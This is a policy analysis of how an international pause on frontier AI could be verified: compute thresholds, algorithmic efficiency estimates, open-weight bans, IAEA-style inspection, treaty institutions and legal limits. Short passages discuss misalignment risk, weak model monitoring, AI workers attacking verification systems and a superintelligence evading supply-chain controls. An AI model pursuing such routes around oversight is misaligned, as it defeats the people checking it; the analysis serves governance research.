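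In October, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because it thought the models were not capable enough to do such harm (METR 2026, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and examples left out of the public version made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared. METR was also unsure that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

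This result is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on monitoring, because limited capability is a reason that will no longer hold as models improve. Anthropic had also agreed to the scrutiny, which a government with something to hide would not do.

### Models that anyone can download

A regime cannot recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded, but it can make them less useful. It can leave them off the list of approved models, so that large monitored data centres may not run them, though small clusters would still do so. It can tell websites to stop hosting them, which would hinder newcomers but not anyone with a copy. It can restrict further training of them, subject to the gaps described above.

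A regime has the most influence over new releases. In late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. Scher guesses that the methods known to the open-source community are perhaps several months behind the frontier. If the gap stays that small, anyone will be able to download a model close to today's best closed ones during 2027, unless a rule prevents it. An American rule alone would not prevent this, since the leading open-weight developers are in China.

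The regime would need to ban the release of model weights as well as large training runs. Otherwise, any company that trained a model before the training ban could still publish that model's weights, and even a single release could not be undone.

Plan A would ban new open-weight models and have companies publish their algorithms in exchange. Outsiders could still study how AI systems work and build on the methods, but turning a method into a powerful model would require many chips, which inspectors would be monitoring. Published weights remove that obstacle because the training that requires those chips has already been done.

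Publishing the algorithms could weaken the ban, however, because people could use them to improve open-weight models they already had. The trade is also unequal. A university department that now downloads and adapts a strong model could read how the next one works but could not afford to train it, so it would have to use that model on the terms of whichever company ran it. And the ban protects only weights that stay secret, so anyone who stole and published them would defeat it.

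### Weapons and phones

The Oxford Martin report by Harack and colleagues found that the use of AI is hardest to verify in weapons and mobile devices. A data centre has a fixed address, a large power supply and cables that inspectors can tap, whereas a drone carries its model on an onboard chip and may need no connection at all. Its owner also has good military reasons to keep inspectors away. Inspectors who did examine a drone would learn only which software it contained that day, and an update could replace that software after they left.

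Phones and laptops would be hard to monitor because there are billions of them and a small model can run on one without sending anything over a network. Inspectors could more realistically check such models while developers were training them in monitored data centres, but they would have little influence over what happened to a copy after that.

How much this matters depends on the rule's purpose. An agreement on autonomous weapons would have to cover the weapons themselves. A regime that aimed only to prevent superintelligence could leave most small devices alone, because they have too little memory to run the largest models and are far too slow to train one. It could do so only as long as dangerous abilities required large models.

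## Keeping control as the compute needed falls

Because better algorithms and training data keep lowering the compute a model needs, a fixed limit in FLOP gets looser every year, even if everybody obeys it. If the compute needed falls by a constant factor *g* each year, a capability that takes *C* FLOP today comes under a threshold *T* after

years = ln(*C*/*T*) ÷ ln(*g*)

A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would drop below a ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP after 4.2 years if the compute needed falls by a factor (*g*) of 3 each year, and after two years if *g* is 10. Lowering the threshold to 10^23 FLOP adds only 2.1 years in the first case and one year in the second.

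The formula is most reliable for capabilities that some model already has. Nobody knows *C* for superintelligence, so nobody can calculate when the compute needed to build it would fall below a given threshold.

### Estimates of the yearly fall

The threefold yearly fall used so far in these calculations comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, also from a 2024 study.

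Newer estimates are mostly higher. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten tests. For each score, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average using Scher's own weights. As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese Qwen series, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one took about a tenth of the compute to train and scored higher.

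The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) gives a sixfold fall, and a direct comparison of models, much like Scher's, gives about tenfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the prices customers pay to run models. It finds that the price of a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year, and it attributes about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware. These figures measure the cost of running a model, which need not fall as fast as the cost of training one.

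Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of this evidence and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Its author says this guess might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Range | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5–64× | 4.2 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | none given here | 4.2 |
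| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 2–50× | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 2–50× | 2.0 |
| MIRI, median line | 16× | 2–200× for the forecast of 20× | 1.7 |

### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher measures catch-up, meaning how quickly later developers can match a capability others have already reached. Catch-up may be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know that the goal is possible and can use the leading model to generate training data. Catch-up is the right measure for a regime meant to keep today's strongest capabilities from spreading. For superintelligence, which nobody has built, progress at the frontier matters more, and it is harder to measure.

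The data are also limited. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and few tests stay useful for long. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Extended over a year, that one comparison implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. The trend lines in Scher's main analysis show yearly falls ranging from twofold to 30,000-fold. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* depends heavily on just 12 models from Meta's Llama series.

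Newer models may also look more efficient than they are. Developers train them to do well on the tests, and reasoning models use more compute on each answer, which training compute doesn't include. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic raised both objections and called the method unreliable, but made a forecast close to Scher's. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a September 2025 model that took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher forecast that a year later somebody would match its score with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The critic forecast 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold fall.

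Either figure would be a problem for the MIRI agreement. At the speed assumed here, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s performs 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP in 11 months and 3 × 10^23 in 18 months. If the forecasts are roughly right, the exemption for small clusters already allows an owner to train, in that time, a model that matches the test scores of a leading open-weight model from 2025.

Researchers also disagree about where the gains come from. Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, calculate that better algorithms may have raised training efficiency only 20-fold in ten years for very small runs of 10^16 FLOP, or about 35% a year. At 10^23 FLOP, their results imply a 2.2-fold gain each year. A strict cap on compute might therefore slow the fall in compute needed, because developers could no longer benefit from methods that work best in very large runs.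 But a cap of 10^24 FLOP would still allow runs large enough to benefit from the known methods.

Epoch AI suspects that better data explain much of the rest. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. At *g* = 3, that reduction equals more than three years of ordinary progress. Distillation needs a strong model to learn from, so it reduces the compute needed for existing abilities without creating stronger ones. Under a halt, developers could distill only from models that already exist.

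### How much a research ban would slow the fall

All these estimates cover years when thousands of people were free to look for improvements. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of research bans on compute needs to future work, so the best anyone can do is apply the formula to Scher's guess that 1–10% of the research effort would remain.

The simplest assumption is that a tenth of the effort produces a tenth of the progress. Then ln(*g*) shrinks to a tenth of its value, and the wait grows tenfold. This probably overstates how much a ban would slow progress, because researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's work, so losing 90% of them may reduce progress by much less than 90%. The last two columns assume, only as an illustration, that progress varies with the square root of effort.

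| Research effort left | Proportional, *g* = 3 | Proportional, *g* = 10 | Square root, *g* = 3 | Square root, *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.2 years | 2 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 10% | 42 years | 20 years | 13 years | 6 years |
| 1% | 419 years | 200 years | 42 years | 20 years |

I would not rely on any single cell, but the spread is informative. Depending on the assumptions, a ban extends the useful life of a threshold by anything from a few years to centuries.

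Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a small group putting in steady effort would probably make slower progress over the decades. But AI systems can do research too. If they made the remaining researchers ten times as productive, a group with 10% of the former effort would progress at the old pace.

AI research by AI systems could also make *g* rise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers. In the model, AI systems must take over more research tasks and do each task with less compute, both fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. The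 model leaves out the compute that experiments need and does not describe research under a ban, but it does show that a planner cannot safely treat *g* as a constant.

### Faster chips, scattered sites and home computers

Better chips make hardware cheaper and easier to hide, though a model still needs the same number of FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites estimates that computation per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year and computation per watt 1.6-fold. After five years of that growth in computation per watt, a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s would draw about 1 megawatt instead of 10, well below the smallest site that public methods reliably find. If *g* = 3 as well, the power needed to train a given capability in a given time falls almost fivefold a year. The MIRI agreement would slow the hardware gains by restricting chip research.

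Developers can also spread a training run over distant sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres. Each would draw about 6 megawatts, the same as 5,500 American homes. If the split made the run 30% more expensive, a government determined to cheat could easily afford it.

Google trained its Gemini 1 and 1.5 models across several data centres connected by its own fast network. Decentralised runs, which use slower connections, are much smaller. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful one reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and it used dedicated AI chips in different places. This gap matters less under a halt, because if a frontier run takes 10^27 FLOP, 0.1% of it is 10^24, the size at which the MIRI agreement bans training. Even if decentralised runs never grew, better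 methods would let one of that size match today's frontier after 6.3 years at *g* = 3, or three years at *g* = 10.

Consumer devices are a more remote worry. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. Slow connections and small memories make each device far less useful than its raw speed suggests. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Chinese government might just manage to enlist that many devices, but not in secret. However, after three years the share needed for the same model would fall to 0.2–0.4% at *g* = 3, or to less than 0.01% at *g* = 10, provided the better methods also worked on phones and home computers. Cryptocurrency miners have already shown that strangers will pool their machines for money.

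### Tightening the limits

The obvious response is to lower the training threshold by a factor of *g* each year. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 after 4.2 years if *g* = 3, or after two years if *g* = 10. A single H100 can perform 10^22 FLOP in nine and a half months, so inspectors would then have to account for individual chips.

The permitted cluster would also have to shrink. Halving it from 16 H100s to eight, as Scher and colleagues suggest might become necessary, would make up for 7.6 months of progress at *g* = 3 and 3.6 months at *g* = 10. Cutting it to one H100, the smallest number the regime could permit, would make up for 2.5 years at *g* = 3 and 1.2 years at *g* = 10.

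As a regime covers smaller sites, it has to deal with different kinds of owners. If it monitors only sites with 10,000 chips or more, these are mostly large companies and governments. At 100 chips, it has to distinguish data centres from the millions of ordinary businesses that use about as much electricity. At eight chips or fewer, it reaches university departments, small firms and some individuals. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors can still monitor known chips at these sizes, but at a growing cost.

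Plan A has a separate response for consumer hardware. If production seemed likely to roughly double from its current level, governments could cap the output of ordinary consumer chips and let manufacturers trade permits, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they cannot train AI. Redesigned chips would be exempt from the cap. At current growth rates, production would not double until the mid-2030s, though an economic boom driven by AI could make that happen sooner.

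Astral Codex Ten stresses that nobody would need a licence for a laptop. The companies that design and make chips for phones, computers and games would bear the burden, as would their customers, through higher prices. Somebody would have to check that the redesigned chips couldn't train AI, and older devices would remain in use for years. The trigger is also incomplete, because better algorithms have the same effect as more devices. At *g* = 3, algorithmic improvements match the effect of a doubling in under eight months. Plan A would slow algorithmic research, so this should take longer under the deal.

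Unlike a halt, Plan A could also rely on monitored projects to stay ahead of small ones, since the same algorithms still give better results with more compute.

### How long a regime could last

Under the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, the controls have to hold from 2029 to 2040. The summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) says the plan assumes about ten years before untrackable compute becomes feasible.

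The formula shows roughly what that assumption requires. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^28 FLOP today, and inspectors can find any site with more than 10,000 H100s. A site just below that size performs 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. It could reach the capability after four years at *g* = 3, and after less than two at *g* = 10. To get ten years, *g* would have to stay below about 1.55. If research effort fell to a tenth and progress fell with the square root of effort, the window would be 12.6 years at an original *g* of 3 and six years at an original *g* of 10. Ten years is therefore plausible if the deal greatly slows research, and optimistic if it doesn't. The 10^28 figure is only an example, and a larger *C* would lengthen the window.

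Pessimists doubt that the compute needed would fall gradually. A commenter on AI Futures Project's scenario expects that researchers who can communicate freely will probably discover and publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. The human brain is a reason to take this seriously, because it suggests that today's requirements are far above the physical minimum. A common rough estimate puts the brain's computation at 10^15 FLOP per second, about the peak speed of one H100, which comes to about 10^24 FLOP over thirty years. It is unknown whether any algorithm could learn as efficiently on a chip.

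The Plan A team considers such a jump unlikely, but one member writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the possibility would be more worrying if there were a reason to expect much more effort to go into finding one. Large numbers of AI researchers might be such a reason.

Capable AI could also defeat the monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that security experts plan for attacks by the equivalent of about 1,000 people with a budget of $1 billion. With AI at the level of human experts, a state might put 100,000 AI workers on such an attack. A superintelligent system might find a way to make advanced chips without the supply chain that inspectors watch. Plan A is more exposed to attacks by AI workers than a halt would be, because it would allow AI at the level of top human experts by 2035 and then rely on verification for another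 five years. The same AI could help inspectors improve their methods, if they could trust it.

### What would let a regime end

The MIRI agreement would halt development until someone can build superintelligence safely, so nobody can set its end date in advance. Plan A sets 2040 as the end of its pause, but it too uses the pause for research on preventing misalignment. If that research failed, the governments would have to choose in 2040 between restarting unsafely and extending the pause as their controls weakened.

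Somebody would have to decide when the condition had been met. One possible test is a safety case, a structured argument that a particular AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer would write it before training or releasing the system, and an international body would accept or reject it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists four arguments a developer might make:

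- the system isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe
- safeguards around it would prevent one
- it could cause one but will behave well
- AI advisers that people already have reason to trust say it is safe

The first cannot be used for superintelligence. The second becomes harder to defend as the system gets better at finding ways around safeguards, and the last two depend on knowing how to make a capable AI trustworthy. The report used compute thresholds as its example on the grounds that AI safety was too poorly understood to build rules on. A threshold is thus partly a substitute for a safety test, and a regime could start to relax it once a convincing test existed.

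Control would still be needed after one safety case was accepted, because other developers could build unsafe systems, and by then they might need much less compute. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the approved developer kept to its own plan. A halt would more likely become a licensing system than end, unless people found a reliable defence against unsafe AI built elsewhere.

How a regime ends also matters, because the chips and ideas that accumulated under it remain. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the plan, quotes a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents for the United States in 2032, about 250 times the world stock of 20.2 million cited earlier. If the deal collapsed, or a state withdrew for political reasons, the owners of that hardware could switch it to capabilities research at once. A long halt would leave fewer chips but some unused ideas. Ten years of research at a tenth of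 its former pace would make the same chips three times as effective if *g* had been 3, and ten times as effective if it had been 10. Governments could limit the jump in capabilities by raising the permitted compute in steps and testing the models at each step, but inspectors would have to stay in place while the limits rose.

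## Institutions and inspection rights across borders

A treaty can provide for Chinese inspectors to enter a data centre in Texas, but they will get in only if American law obliges the owner to admit them. A regime's institutions have to secure that access, find inspectors whom rival governments accept, settle disputes, pay for the work, and update the rules about as fast as the technology changes.

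Existing treaties are slowest at changing their rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the substances it controls, and an extended list covering Novichok nerve agents came into force 27 months after one was used to poison a former Russian spy in England in March 2018. If the compute needed for a given AI capability fell threefold a year, it would fall almost twelvefold in 27 months.

### Three designs

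Under Plan A, the American and Chinese governments would each regulate their own companies and check the other's work. Scher and colleagues note that the main nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow also left verification to the two parties. Argentina and Brazil have gone further since 1991, with a joint agency that sends each country's inspectors to the other's nuclear sites. Plan A would not require a new global institution. Because each country's inspectors would also check the other country, regulators would not have to be independent of their own governments, which would be hard to achieve in China.

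Neither the United States nor China has such a regulator yet. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies or groups of agencies that help govern frontier AI, and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation, release decisions or talks with China on reducing risk. China's ministries have a similar problem. The AI Futures Project has since suggested that domestic regulation might come first and expand into an international deal, which would at least create an American regulator to do the checking.

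The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes national regulators in detail but gives no procedure for settling disputes between states. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that verification is never "trustless", because each side must still trust the inspectors, the standards of evidence and whoever decides disputes. Even with a procedure, a dispute can last for years. In 1983 the United States discovered a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty limiting missile defences. The two countries had a joint commission for such complaints, but Moscow did not admit the violation until 1989.

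The MIRI agreement would create a technical body to run the inspections and an Executive Council above it, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The head of the technical body could immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, so either government could undo it by withholding consent.

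*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is an earlier version of the same text. Its council has 15 members, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected by a conference of all the treaty's members. A majority of the council can order a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a site that another party suspects. Scher and colleagues chose a smaller council, with only the United States and China, so that fewer governments would have to agree before the rules could change. But this council also approves challenge inspections, and it acts only by consensus. As the article on the council stands, either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The agreement supports each country's independent intelligence work, which helps to find suspicious sites but doesn't give inspectors access to them.

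Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare a verification regime with two alternatives, a non-proliferation regime and an international monopoly on advanced AI. They conclude that it is too soon to tell which is most feasible, and recommend steps that would help under all three. A monopoly would make inspection simpler, because any large training run outside the international project would be a violation whatever its purpose. But it would put the most powerful AI in one institution, so states would fight over control of it.

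Governments considered a similar monopoly over atomic energy in 1946. That June, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and license and inspect the rest. Under his plan, no state could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. A UN commission backed the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

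The order of steps would be just as awkward for AI, because a country that is behind would have to open its laboratories before it could be sure that the leader would stop.

| Design | Who sets the rules | Who inspects | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | the two governments | each country's inspectors, at the other's sites | no procedure for disputes |
| MIRI agreement | a technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | the technical body and both countries | either veto |
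| International monopoly | the body that owns the technology | the same body | who controls the body |

### How nuclear inspection works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the longest experience of inspecting a technology with both civilian and military uses. Each state declares its nuclear material and the design of its facilities. Operators measure what they hold, and inspectors check the accounts with a simple equation:

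missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of plutonium is rarely zero, because nobody can measure plutonium dissolved in acid exactly. A large plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel may handle eight tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% measurement error would be 80 kilograms, ten times the amount that the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb.

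Chips are much easier to account for because they can be counted individually and have serial numbers. Suppose a data centre starts the quarter with 50,000 H100s, receives 12,000 and ships out 5,000. Inspectors should find 57,000. If they find 56,680, measurement error can't explain the missing 320, which are just enough to perform 10^24 FLOP in 90 days.

Between visits the IAEA relies on seals, which show whether anybody has opened a container, and on cameras that record who moved what. How often inspectors need to return depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into parts for a weapon:

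| Material | Amount that counts as significant | Time to make weapon parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium | 75 kg | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The detection goal for plutonium metal is longer than the time a state would need to turn the metal into weapon components, so even a well-run inspection system can detect a diversion too late. For AI, the equivalent of a significant amount of nuclear material might be a training run of 10^24 FLOP. A site with 100,000 H100s could finish that run in seven hours, about a hundredth of the shortest nuclear detection goal.

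The IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol in 1997, six years after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme. Until then, the agency could do little about sites that a state had not declared. The protocol covers activities such as mining uranium and making centrifuges. It gives inspectors access to more places, usually with 24 hours' notice but sometimes with only two, and lets them take swabs that can reveal traces of nuclear material. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

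Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assessed 24 of the agency's tools for use on AI. The paper discusses three in detail:

- A database of news, scientific papers, trade announcements and social media posts, which the IAEA refreshes twice a day. Krawec rates an AI version highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission.
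- Voluntary reports beyond what a state owes. Krawec rates these as moderately feasible, since AI companies already publish documents on their models' abilities and risks, but they would have to agree to add more.
- A complete list of the material at a site. The AI equivalent would cover chips, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling systems. Krawec gives it a low rating because no body has the power to demand such a list.

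These ratings reflect how easily somebody could start, and the methods that are easiest to start mostly yield the least valuable evidence. Inspectors would learn far more from a verified count of chips than from a collection of news reports. More broadly, Krawec recommends comparing information from several independent sources, as the IAEA does, so that a false declaration would have to be consistent with all of them to escape detection.

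### Where the comparison fails

A state that wants a nuclear weapon has to divert nuclear material from its declared use, and inspectors use accounts, seals and cameras to detect that. The owner of AI chips could train a forbidden model without moving them, leaving every count correct and every seal intact, so inspectors also need ways to check what the chips compute.

Inspectors can swab a site and find particles of enriched uranium years after the work ended, but a chip used for a forbidden training run looks like any other once its memory is wiped. Unlike plutonium, the trained model can also be copied and carried out of the building on a portable drive.

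The IAEA inspects most strictly in states that have promised not to have nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which of their facilities it may inspect. An AI regime would instead have to be strictest in the United States and China, which have never let an international agency inspect their nuclear sites that strictly.

Cost is a smaller problem. The IAEA's safeguards department has around 900 staff and a regular budget of roughly €150 million a year, and it monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. An AI inspectorate with people permanently on site would be much bigger. It takes about five people to fill one post around the clock, or ten if an American and a Chinese inspector must both be present. With one such joint post at each of a thousand data centres, the inspectorate would need 10,000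 inspectors. At $200,000 each, they would cost $2 billion a year, about 0.3% of what 20.2 million H100s cost at mid-2025 prices. Finding 10,000 people with the right skills whom both governments trust might be harder than paying them.

States can also reject individual inspectors. Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors in 2023, as its agreement allowed. The earlier MIRI draft requires both the accuser and the accused to approve the team for each challenge inspection. Approving lists of inspectors in advance would save time.

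The two MIRI drafts also differ on who pays. The earlier one uses a version of the UN scale of assessments, under which the United States and China currently pay about 42% between them. The later one charges only members of the Executive Council, which at first would be just the United States and China, so they would pay everything. This spares poorer states the cost, but either country could severely disrupt the inspectorate's work by paying late.

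### Inspections that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest right of inspection in any global arms treaty. A member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote. The MIRI agreement cites this procedure as its model, but its council has to approve an inspection before it can begin.

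No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, even though the convention's own investigators concluded that the Syrian air force used chemical weapons after Syria joined. A member that requests one may have to reveal its intelligence, looks foolish if inspectors find nothing, and can expect a demand for an inspection in return. Members have preferred fact-finding missions and requests for technical help. An unused right to inspect may still deter some violations, but an AI regime that relied on challenge inspections to find hidden chips would need its members to request them.

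The procedure is also slow. The host may take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them inside the perimeter. In that time, 6,400 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. The earlier MIRI draft allows 24 hours and has officials watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. These measures would catch chips being driven away, but the owner could still wipe the disks.

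States have long disagreed about how many inspections to allow. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the difference between Washington and Moscow over a complete ban on nuclear tests came down to the number of on-site inspections. The Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets offered three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer left underground tests legal. The earlier MIRI draft permits 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, though the council can change the limit. If satellite analysis wrongly flagged a thousand buildings in a large country, inspectors would need 50 years at that rate to visit them all.

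### What existing law supplies

No law in force gives foreign inspectors the right to enter a data centre and check what its chips compute, but several laws require AI companies to collect and disclose information that inspectors could use. The details of the three American laws below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), except those on audits, which come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

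| Law | What it requires of large developers | In force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | safety evaluations and reports of serious incidents | duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections, incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
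| Illinois's SB 315 | annual independent audits | January 2027; audits from 2028 |

The European Commission has the widest powers. It alone enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it can evaluate a model, demand documents and order a company to withdraw it from the European market. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the duty to report serious incidents may not cover a failure that causes no physical damage, because the definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems, not for the frontier models behind them. The Commission has tried to close part of this gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches in its guidelines.

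GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that under California's SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies can check their claims. New York's law applies to developers with revenue above $500 million. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, a trivial sum for companies of that size.

The Illinois audits come closest to inspection. An auditor who visits once a year can examine a company's procedures, but could not detect a forbidden training run that takes a week. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

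None of the four laws limits the size of a training run or requires chips to be counted, and none would reveal a secret government project. The AI Act exempts military and national security uses. American states cannot regulate federal laboratories or make treaties, so a global regime would need a US federal law. The federal government has relied mostly on voluntary promises and improvisation. In June, around the time it restricted Anthropic's models, the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*.

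National rules could still be a first stage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes first requiring risk assessments before large training runs, then better security, and finally usage reports and data-centre audits. An international agency modelled on the IAEA would oversee the national regulators. Its inspectors would have far less to set up if companies already kept audited records in a common format.

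### Military sites

An exemption for military data centres would be the easiest concession to negotiate and might do the most damage. A base with 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in under three days. Governments could also move a civilian project onto a base to avoid inspection.

Inspectors have struggled to get timely access to military sites. In early 2012, the IAEA asked Iran for access to a building at the Parchin military complex where it suspected past weapons research. It gained access in September 2015, after satellite images had shown extensive work at the site. Host states also have reason to worry that inspections will be used for spying. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi leaders.

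*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that traditional arms control is ill-suited to human-level AI. It suggests new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel", to separate military from civilian applications. Separating them would be difficult because the same model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army.

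A more modest solution is "managed access", which both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Additional Protocol allow. The host may cover equipment, switch off screens and choose the inspectors' route, as long as the inspectors can still answer the question they were sent to settle. At a military data centre, they might count sealed racks and check the limits on power and traffic without seeing any prompts. That could be enough to rule out a large training run, but it could not show whether the military was using an existing model for forbidden research. States would therefore probably have to exempt military sites from a rule on research or rely on spies to check compliance.

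### Trade secrets, searches and cloud services

A company's rivals would benefit from much of what an AI inspector sees. The earlier MIRI draft keeps information about declared training runs inside the inspectorate unless it finds a violation. Under the later agreement, the United States and China also receive it so that both can verify compliance independently. A French developer that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to let the technical body examine its code and data, and information about the run would go to the United States and China, whose companies it competes with. The agreement forbids inspectors to take storage devices or data out of the building, but it can't prevent them from remembering useful ideas.

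The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner objects. They can get one without suspecting that owner of anything, as long as the inspection follows a neutral plan. Routine visits to registered data centres could probably meet that standard.

Challenge inspections are more difficult. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, for any challenge inspection the owner did not consent to. Secret foreign intelligence may be hard to present to a judge, and a training run can finish in the hours it takes to obtain a warrant. A 1998 American law also lets the President refuse any inspection under the convention that might threaten national security, although the treaty allows no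 refusal. The Senate could easily attach the same conditions to an AI treaty, and China would then have little reason to accept stricter ones.

Other parts of the Constitution also affect what the regime could require. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could take private chips into monitored facilities under its power to seize property for public use, but it would have to compensate the owners. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers algorithms but not model weights, and that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, a form of censorship that American courts rarely permit. Controls on chips therefore look legally safer in the United States than controls on algorithms or research.

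Cloud computing can spread a single violation across several legal systems. A Chinese company might rent chips in Malaysia from an American firm. Malaysia can let inspectors into the data centre, the American firm has the billing records, and only the customer knows what the job was for. A 2018 American law lets authorities demand data that American providers store abroad. A 2021 Chinese law forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without government approval. A company may therefore have to break one country's law to comply with a demand from another.

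A treaty could make each state responsible for the computing done on chips in its territory, whoever owns or rents them. Inspectors would then know which government to approach. Every host state would need the power to suspend a foreign customer's computing job within hours, and staff who could recognise when to do so. Small countries with large data centres would need outside help, because a single site could hold more computing power than their regulators had ever dealt with.

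### How inspection changes the incentive to race

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), published on the legal site Just Security, argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. Whether that holds depends on what each expects the other to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, a race between both at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. If it thinks the other side will hold back with probability *p*, holding back has an expected value of 3*p* and racing has one of 1 + *p*, so holding back is better only if *p* is above 50%.

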